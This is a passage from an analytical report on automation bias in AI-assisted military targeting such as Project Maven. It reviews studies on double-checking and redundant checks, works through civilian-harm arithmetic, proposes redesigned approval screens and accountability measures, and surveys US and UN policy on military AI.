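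The rarity of wrong targets also has little to do with automation. Better analysts would make them rarer too, and the approver would presumably become less alert in the same way, but few people would see that as a reason to want less accurate analysts.

### Sharing the work with others

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people put in less effort when a machine has already done the same task. It analysed results from 42 students who looked for 96 defects in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received images that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. All the defects in the first 240 images were marked, but five in the last 80 were not.

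Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched for about as long, uncovered about as much of each image and said they had tried hard. The students with the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them, as some of the medical students and radiologists did. The evidence is not strong, because the groups were small and the difference would narrowly miss the usual standard of significance on a two-sided test.

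The robot and student together still did much better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who kept those marks and found 3.3 of the other five would finish with about 94. Students working alone found about 77, or 80 percent.

A second person should help in the same way. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, explains that if one inspector finds 70 percent of faults, two who work independently should find 91 percent and three should find 97.3 percent. But in practice, inspectors usually know about each other and may adjust their effort.

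In one of Skitka's experiments, adding a second person made no significant difference to how many events students missed. Forty-eight students did the simulated flying task alone and another 96 did it in pairs. Overall, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce. If the members of a pair had watched independently, and each had missed 1.85, the pair would have missed about 0.6. But the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so distraction may explain the result as well as reduced effort does.

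Cymek describes a similar result from a simulated chemical plant, where two people together cross-checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person did alone. Cymek's own experiment, which gave a more encouraging result, had people search images resembling breast X-rays for the letter E, either alone, as the first of two inspectors, or as the second. Second inspectors, who saw marks they believed came from their partner, spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone.

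In the last quarter of the images, the marks stopped and nine targets remained to be found. Second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of them and people working alone found 3.21, which is practically the same. The combined finds of first and second inspectors came to 6.06, slightly more than two people working alone would have found, perhaps because the first inspectors knew that someone would see their marks and took more care. The teams were partly artificial, since the second inspectors saw scripted marks rather than their partners' real ones. But the result suggests that a later check can improve an earlier one. An analyst who expects the approver to open the folder may prepare it more carefully.

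Hospitals have much more experience with double-checking. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but the second nurse usually already knew the first nurse's answer, so the checks were seldom independent. Non-independent checks took an average of 6.4 minutes and were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing the number or severity of errors.

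An approver who reads "no match" before opening the folder is in much the same position as the second nurse.

Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses did a double-check that the rules did not require. Nurses who volunteer for extra work may be more careful in general, so the check may not account for all of the difference.

Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review that found three good-quality studies, only one of which linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. This 29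 percent reduction is smaller than the 70 percent reduction expected if a second nurse checked independently and caught 70 percent of errors.

Some double-checks miss an error even when they cover the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were already present when nurses double-checked and still reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without recognising the error.

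People often, but not always, try less hard when others are also checking. None of these studies gives good evidence that a second checker makes the combined result worse. A second check more commonly fails by taking time and adding little.

### Machines that keep working

In the circuit-board experiment, the robot marked every defect for about an hour before it missed any, so during that time the students gained nothing by searching the rest of each image. They may have become less attentive because they trusted a reliable machine, because they shared the task, or because unmarked defects were so rare. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it isn't evidence of three independent effects that add up.

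The first reviewer's reliability does seem to matter separately in some studies. In an experiment Cymek describes, people who checked a document after someone else spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer had been less reliable. People can also recover from this drop in effort. In the search for the letter E, second inspectors examined slightly more of each image after their partner's marks stopped, while everyone else was examining less. They could do this because they noticed that targets were going unmarked, but an approver may not notice a similar lapse for months.

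It is often sensible for approvers to check a program's results less closely when the program is more accurate. Suppose there are 20 wrong targets. If one program catches 80 percent of them and a careful approver catches 60 percent of the rest, 1.6 get through. If a better program catches 95 percent and the approver catches none of the rest, only one gets through, so the second process is safer despite its less careful approver.

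The danger comes when the program's performance drops but the approver keeps checking in the same way. If the better program moves to a region where it catches only 40 percent of the 20 wrong targets, 12 go unflagged. An approver used to catching one in ten unflagged errors will miss 10.8 of them. Someone who had never had the program, and who misses 40 percent of all wrong targets, would miss eight.

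The first Maven models correctly detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which draws on reporting about Katrina Manson's book. Those models are long out of date and looked for objects rather than checking targets, but any program may do worse in a place unlike those where its makers tested it.

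### A weaker approver in a better process

The table shows how these effects combine for an approver who would miss 8 of the 20 wrong targets when working without any program. As before, the program flags 16 of the 20.

| Situation | Unflagged errors missed | Correct flags overridden | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | – | – | 8 |
| Program, approver as careful as before | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
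| Program, approver catches one in ten unflagged errors | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Program, approver catches no unflagged errors | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Program, approver catches one in ten and overrides 30% of correct flags | 3.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

In the third row, the approver catches only 10 percent of the errors the program leaves unflagged, instead of 60 percent, yet the number of wrong targets approved still falls by more than half. Over-trust in clearances can't reverse the benefit here, because the program leaves only four errors unflagged and the approver used to miss eight.

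Overriding correct flags can make the process worse than having no program. If the approver catches one in ten of the unflagged errors, this happens once people override more than 27.5 percent of the correct flags. Anyone worried about extra checks therefore has at least as much reason to examine the warnings people dismiss as the clearances they accept.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how good a checker has to be. Let *p* be the share of errors that the program flags. Using the students' miss rates with correct alerts, with missing alerts and with no alerts, in that order, the program makes no difference overall when

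0.083*p* + 0.778(1 − *p*) = 0.491

which gives a *p* of about 0.41. A program that flagged more than about 41 percent of the errors would have reduced the total number missed, even though it made students much worse at finding the rest. At 80 percent, they would have missed about 22 percent of all errors, less than half as many as without it.

The calculation assumes that students rely on the program equally whatever its quality, but they would probably rely more on a better one. Even if they missed every error it failed to flag, the break-even point would rise only to about 56 percent.

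The better people do without help, the more accurate a checker has to be to improve their results. In Skitka's flying task, students already did well without the aid. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, students with the aid got about 83 right, compared with 72 for students without it. On the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, students with it got about six fewer right than students without it, so the aid still helped overall. At those rates, students would have done better without the aid if it had mishandled more than about 20 events in 100.

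These totals don't show who is harmed by the remaining errors. Suppose again that the 16 flagged targets are on the protected-site list and the four unflagged ones are buildings with unlisted clinics. Without the program, an approver who catches 60 percent of every kind of error would approve strikes on 1.6 of the clinics, compared with 3.6 for an approver who has the program and catches 10 percent. The process as a whole is much safer with the program, but patients in unlisted clinics are more than twice as likely to die in an attack.

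That comparison favors the unaided approver, who may have little chance of noticing an unlisted clinic from the folder. If approvers would rarely notice such clinics with or without the program, adding it barely lowers the chance of catching them. The objection is stronger for errors that a person would easily see but the program does not check for, such as a playground in a photograph. It would be reasonable to ask a military that adds the program to use some of the time saved to look for those errors.

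### Checks that share a source

If a second checker also catches 80 percent of errors and works independently, it will reduce the four errors that the first one leaves to an average of 0.8. If it searches the same list, and all four errors are clinics missing from that list, it will find none of them. If only two of the four errors come from the shared list, it will miss those two and an average of 0.4 of the other two.

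When several safeguards fail together for the same reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied the idea to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that more guards could reduce security in three ways. The guards might share a weakness. They might leave the work to one another, which he called social shirking. Managers who felt safer might also take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

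One bad check can undermine the others, just as a guard who secretly works for attackers can help them get past the other guards. A checking program can do similar damage by accident if it passes on a wrong label. If software labels a school as a barracks and later programs rely on that label, each new check can make the approver more confident without adding any information.

An approver sees the same two green ticks whether or not the checks are independent. In the example, two independent programs would reduce the chance that a cleared target is wrong from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, assuming both raise false alarms at the same rate. Two programs that read the same list would reduce it only to 0.45 percent. An approver who assumed the checks were independent would therefore think the chance of a wrong target was less than a quarter of what it is.

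Human reviewers can also rely on the same source. According to The Decoder, officials reviewed the Minab site several times, but no one updated the database. If each reviewer relied on the same old record, their reviews were not separate confirmations.

Even an independent second checker adds false alarms. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of the sound targets it examines, it will add about 88 false flags to the 98 from the first program, and the share of flags that are right will fall from 14 percent to about 9 percent. The extra false alarms may lead officers to override more of the correct flags. If they used to override 10 percent of correct flags, the second checker will stop helping when they override about 23 percent. Above that rate, a headquarters that bought a good, independent program would end up with more wrong strikes, even if no one trusted a clearance more than before.

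Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, not that it usually does. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as managers added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode failure. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards behave that way. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments show only that managers need to think carefully about the number of guards. He noted that Sagan had acknowledged this, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

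The strongest argument for adding a check to targeting is that it can use information the existing checks don't. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A clinic that opened eight months ago might well appear on a public map long before anyone enters it in a military database. The clinic's owner wants patients to find it, while an intelligence analyst may have no reason to look at that street.

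Suppose a public map shows two of the four unlisted clinics, and checking targets against it also wrongly flags one in 50 of the sound targets that the first program cleared. Officers would get about 20 new flags, two of them correct. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours and, if officers had an even chance of recognising each error, would stop one wrong strike on average. Rechecking all 886 cleared targets would take 74 hours for each wrong strike stopped. The officers reviewing flags would probably have better than an even chance, because they would know from the map what to look for.

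Public maps also have errors. They may be sparse in rural areas or out of date after people flee a town, and an enemy could add a false hospital to protect a weapons store. These problems are a reason to have a person examine each flag instead of relying on the map alone. They are a weaker reason to drop the comparison, since even an incomplete map can show something missing from the military list.

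### Safety spent on speed

Overcompensation can happen even when the approver makes no mistake. If checks make each target safer to approve, commanders may decide to approve more targets, allow less time for each, or assign fewer people to review them. A driver makes a similar choice by buying better brakes and then driving faster.

In the example, the program reduces wrong approvals from 8 to 3.6 per 1,000 targets. If a headquarters then approves more than about 2.2 times as many targets, it will make more wrong strikes than before, even though each target is less likely to be wrong. With the same staff, officers would also have less than half as long to check each target. If they then caught none of the unflagged errors, doubling the number of targets would cancel the benefit.

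Officials have described a larger increase for Maven. If a headquarters went from 1,000 targets a day without a program to 5,000 with one, wrong approvals would rise from 8 to 18 a day at these rates. A commander comparing error rates would see an improvement, even though people living near the targets would face more than twice as many mistakes.

Using the added safety to carry out more strikes can be reasonable, since destroying missile launchers sooner may save lives and a faster campaign might end a war earlier. But commanders should count those benefits separately and not call the result safer because the error rate per target has fallen. The software does not require more strikes, so commanders could also keep the number of targets the same and spend the time saved on harder cases.

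Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for the effect of early military AI in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The analysis, which The Intercept also published, uses records from Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
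| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to the higher rate of deaths per strike. The increase in strikes is consistent with the military using better software to do more, which was one of Maven's aims.

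But the figures don't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any new software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it.

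Shabibi's narrower main conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which took over much of the work after Google withdrew in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures don't support that claim, but the policy changes make them a poor test of it.

They are an even poorer test of over-trust in clearances, because the early software searched for possible targets rather than checking them. In Shabibi's account of the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his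 claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The public account does not include what the commander checked between the detection and the attack.

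## Ways to keep the approver checking

In Maven, a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it, according to a New Yorker report cited in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Many proposals for reducing over-trust would add back some effort, which designers call friction. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two kinds. "Reflection machines" present people with questions about their decision, and "defeaters" give them reasons to doubt the software's answer. A fifth click alone would do little, because friction helps only if it makes people look at something they would otherwise have skipped.

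### Judging before seeing the result

An approver could record their own view of the target before seeing the software's results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient to cut the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. They were less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they still accepted some.

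People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. This matters for military software because its makers pay close attention to what users want. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon to the House Armed Services Committee, praised the Maven team for placing engineers alongside military users to study how they work. That is a good way to build software that people will use, but officers who are short of time may well ask for the design that requires the least checking.

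Having approvers judge first could help whether the software reports a pass or just raises no warning, because they have to think about the building before learning that the software found nothing. It doesn't guarantee an independent judgement, since everyone in the West Point experiment answered first and some cadets still gave up right answers. An approver with only a one-line brief also has little to base a judgement on.

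The wording of the question put to the approver probably matters too. An officer can answer "Approve or reject?" by agreeing with whoever nominated the target, but has to look in the target folder to answer "Who uses each floor, and how do we know?"

In the invented example with 886 cleared targets, spending even two minutes on each would take about 30 hours. Officers might also start giving stock answers, just as some pilots answer checklist items without looking. The meal experiment was too short to show whether the benefit lasts. A headquarters could save time by asking only about certain targets, such as buildings in towns, and could make stock answers harder by asking the officer to mark the entrances on the photograph.

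### Showing what the software checked

A check that raises no warning is more informative if the screen lists what the software searched, how old the data are and what it left out. The screen should report a finding, such as "No listed site within 200 metres", and leave the verdict to the approver instead of displaying "cleared". Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to increase when a machine recommends an action instead of just supporting the analysis.

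Giving approvers more information is not always enough. *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published since 2015 and concludes that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust. Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about designs that get people to verify the answer themselves.

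One way to keep approvers checking is to put the evidence within easy reach. Skitka and colleagues thought that when contrary information is hard to obtain, people's reliance on a machine depends much more on attention and effort than on beliefs about its authority. Officers who skip the photograph to save effort should therefore check it more often if it appears on the approval screen instead of several clicks away. This change may do less for officers who look at the photograph but assume that the software is more reliable than their own judgment.

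The main drawback of listing the search's limits is clutter. A note that the search cannot find unlisted clinics would apply to all 886 cleared targets, and officers would soon stop reading it. A note about something unusual in a particular target's data would be more useful, for example that the hospital records for its town are much older than those for the rest of the province.

### Blocking a target with expired intelligence

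An officer can dismiss a warning about old intelligence in a second. Software could instead stop the target from going forward until someone has examined newer evidence. This would enforce the age limit that commands already set.

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a similar block in hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a control group or to a system that almost completely prevented them from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic involved in the 39-fold overdose. Clinicians dropped the order 57 percent of the time with the block and 14 percent without it. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients.

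Delaying a strike can also lead to deaths. Suppose a missile launcher has a 10 percent chance of firing within the next hour, and a launch would kill five people on average. Waiting an hour for a check would lead to an average of 0.5 deaths. If there is a 0.45 percent chance that the target is wrong, and a mistaken strike would kill 50 people, even a perfect check would prevent only about 0.2 deaths on average. In that case it is better to strike without waiting. But delaying a strike on a workshop that assembles drone engines by an hour would do almost no harm, so the same check would be well worth the time.

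A block therefore needs an exception for urgent targets. A senior commander could lift it by giving a name and a reason for each target. Commanders determined to go ahead, as they reportedly were before the Minab strike, could still do so, but they could no longer dismiss a warning about a whole group of targets at once.

People in a hurry may also try to get around the block. If it depends on when someone last reviewed the record, an analyst could lift it by opening the file and saving it again, so it should depend on the date of the evidence instead. A block is most useful against overridden warnings and explicit passes that have gone out of date. It would not help with a clinic that opened after a recent photograph was taken.

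### Planting known errors

Airport screeners also search for very rare objects, and many airports test them with a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners find out afterwards that it was a test, whether or not they reported the object. Their supervisors get a detection rate for each screener. A commander would need a similar figure to know whether approvers are still checking.

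Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded by giving people short practice periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People then stayed more willing to report a target during longer periods with rare targets and no feedback.

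Suppose an approver reviews 40 cleared targets a day. At a rate of 4 wrong targets in 886, the approver would see a wrong one about every five or six days. Adding two folders with planted errors each day would make errors more than ten times as common. After 25 working days, the headquarters would have 50 results for that approver. If the approver caught half of the planted errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between 36 and 64 percent. At ten minutes each, the 50 planted folders would take the approver about eight hours to review.

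Unlike a picture of a gun, which can't hurt anyone, a planted target needs a location that somebody might attack. This is a strong reason to keep planted targets out of live operations. A headquarters could instead use folders of past targets whose true status it now knows, on a computer not connected to the systems that plan strikes. Officers could work through a few before each shift, much like the practice periods in Wolfe's experiment.

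This safer approach would give a less accurate measurement because officers would know they were being tested. Their scores would reflect how well they can check, not how carefully they normally do. The headquarters should also include some sound targets and count how many the officers reject, since the practice might make officers too suspicious. Putting errors in some targets marked with a green tick would test how officers treat clearances, and mixing correct warnings with false ones would test how well they judge which warnings to override.

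### Accountability

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This conflicts with the earlier experiment, where making pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps the professional pilots already felt responsible, so the researchers could add little. If so, accountability may also reduce errors less among experienced officers than it did among students.

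What officers are accountable for also matters. A headquarters that praises them for the number of targets they process makes them accountable for speed, which could easily make them check less.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one person as accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Naming someone helps investigators after a mistake, but few strikes lead to an investigation, so approvers may not expect to explain themselves. The headquarters could pick one approval in 50 at random and ask the officer the next day what they looked at and why they approved the target. For 1,000 approvals, 20 conversations of 15 minutes would take five hours.

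These conversations would work particularly well for overridden warnings, because someone has made a decision and can explain it. They would be unfair to officers who had only seconds for each target, so the reviewers should also ask how much time the officer had and hold the commander responsible if it was too little.

### A reviewer with separate data

A second reviewer should use information that the first check did not, such as public maps, recent commercial satellite images or reports from aid agencies. The reviewer should assess the target before seeing the first check's result.

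Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances. A single AI program may take the same factors into account, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer.

Careful review takes a lot of staff time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. With 1,000 targets, four stages and ten minutes per review, that would take 667 hours. Reviewing only the targets where a hidden error is most likely would take less time. Suppose that 200 of the 886 cleared targets are in towns, including all four with unlisted clinics, and that the second reviewer's sources reveal two of the clinics. Reviewing those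 200 targets would take 33 hours, or about 17 hours for each mistaken strike prevented. Palantir's new re-review feature might do some of these checks, provided that it uses data the first check did not.

This is the best remedy for an explicit pass that was accurate but too narrow.

### Training

The West Point researchers think training may have helped make cadets more sceptical of AI, though they couldn't prove it. However, explicit instructions to double-check did not stop medical students from missing errors, and flawed advice misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training.

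People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being told that it can. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people a program that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who experienced the program's rare failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not always enough. The experiment was small, but its training method is a better model for training officers than a lecture on automation bias.

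Training may be less effective against false clearances than against bad recommendations. In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) but not omission errors (missing a problem the automation didn't flag). An officer may learn to question a recommendation to strike a building without learning to search for problems when the software finds none. Exercises should therefore include target folders that the software passed by mistake. They should also use the same software that officers will work with and be updated when it changes, which makes good training expensive.

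### A redesigned approval screen

Several of these remedies could fit on one screen. Suppose the newest photograph of the fictional drone workshop is seven years old, and the command allows photographs up to one year old for this type of target. The folder is otherwise complete, and nobody has noticed the clinic on the ground floor.

| Usual screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|
| Drone-engine workshop: validated | Valid for planning. Not yet validated for engagement. |
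| No-strike list: green tick | No listed site within 200 metres. Clinic records for this town last updated 19 months ago. Public maps not searched. |
| Photograph with no date | Photograph taken seven years ago. Limit: one year. Approval locked. |
| Expected civilian harm: low | Estimate assumes no civilians on the ground floor. Source: the same photograph. |
| No warnings shown | One warning dismissed: age of photograph. Analyst's name, phone number and reason: "building unchanged". |

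The approver first sees only the photograph, the analyst's short description and the question about who uses each floor. The approver writes that soldiers use the upper floors and that nothing in the folder shows who uses the ground floor. The results in the right-hand column then appear, and they show that the low estimate of civilian harm depends on the old photograph. The estimate is therefore not separate evidence that the building is free of civilians.

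The approver can now request a new photograph or ask a senior commander to lift the lock. The workshop will probably still be there tomorrow, so there is little reason to hurry. A request for a photograph should specify the hours when civilians are most likely to be nearby, because a satellite photograph taken at six in the morning will show an empty street and the lock will open, even though the clinic starts seeing patients at eight.

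A drone that arrives at half past eight may film the queue at the clinic. Meanwhile, the approver sends the location to a reviewer, who searches public maps and may find the clinic's name. Either discovery would be a good reason to stop the strike. If both searches fail, the approver may still make a mistake, but will have looked in places the first check did not.

This screen is only a proposal. The experiment on clearances suggested earlier could test it by adding a group of officers who use it. The researchers should also time these officers and test them again after several weeks, when the question about the floors has become familiar.

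### What official texts require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires some of these features in weapons, but not in software that only advises. Screens and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give "transparent feedback on system status". A similar rule for targeting software could prevent a failed search from looking like a pass. The directive's policy section also requires realistic tests of the weapons, but it does not require anyone to measure how carefully people check.

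In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The order aims to speed up the use of AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says it will also keep AI systems controllable and preserve accountability. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was not convinced, and asked in a letter to Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

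The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons, as Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Under the Declaration, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". But the Declaration is not legally binding and has no provision for testing whether the training works. Steene, who helped develop it, and Jenks write that understanding a system will mitigate the bias, though the experiments on training only partly support this.

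United Nations talks have also dealt mostly with weapons. In 2023, a group of government experts on autonomous weapons agreed that states should, when necessary, give human operators appropriate training and instructions. Governments have since negotiated a draft text about human judgement and control. Separate UN exchanges in June 2026 considered military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urged states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until adequate rules are in place. This would remove the risk of over-trusting an AI's recommendation, but it could also remove a useful safeguard if it stopped software from comparing targets with lists of hospitals.

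Witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They probably spoke at the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which had five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, can draw attention to a problem but can't write laws.

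Other members of Congress have tried to change the rules through the 2027 defence bill. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or influences decisions about using force, including software for developing targets. Clark called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Senate version would require training in how to question and override AI, and a record of incidents in which it failed. The two chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law.

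Just Security also compares six Senate bills on military AI. Few would require reports on failures caused by over-reliance, and none specifies how training should deal with automation bias. Senator Slotkin's bill would let the Pentagon waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, their error rate did not exceed that of trained people. That condition does not measure how well a person catches the machine's mistakes.

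A bill from Senators Kelly and Cotton would require the Pentagon to assess when AI improves or weakens human performance. The assessment could include the share of the automated check's wrong clearances that approvers catch, but the requirement is general enough that the Pentagon could comply without measuring it. Senator Schiff's bill would come closer to ensuring that measurement, because it would require tests of how people and machines work together.
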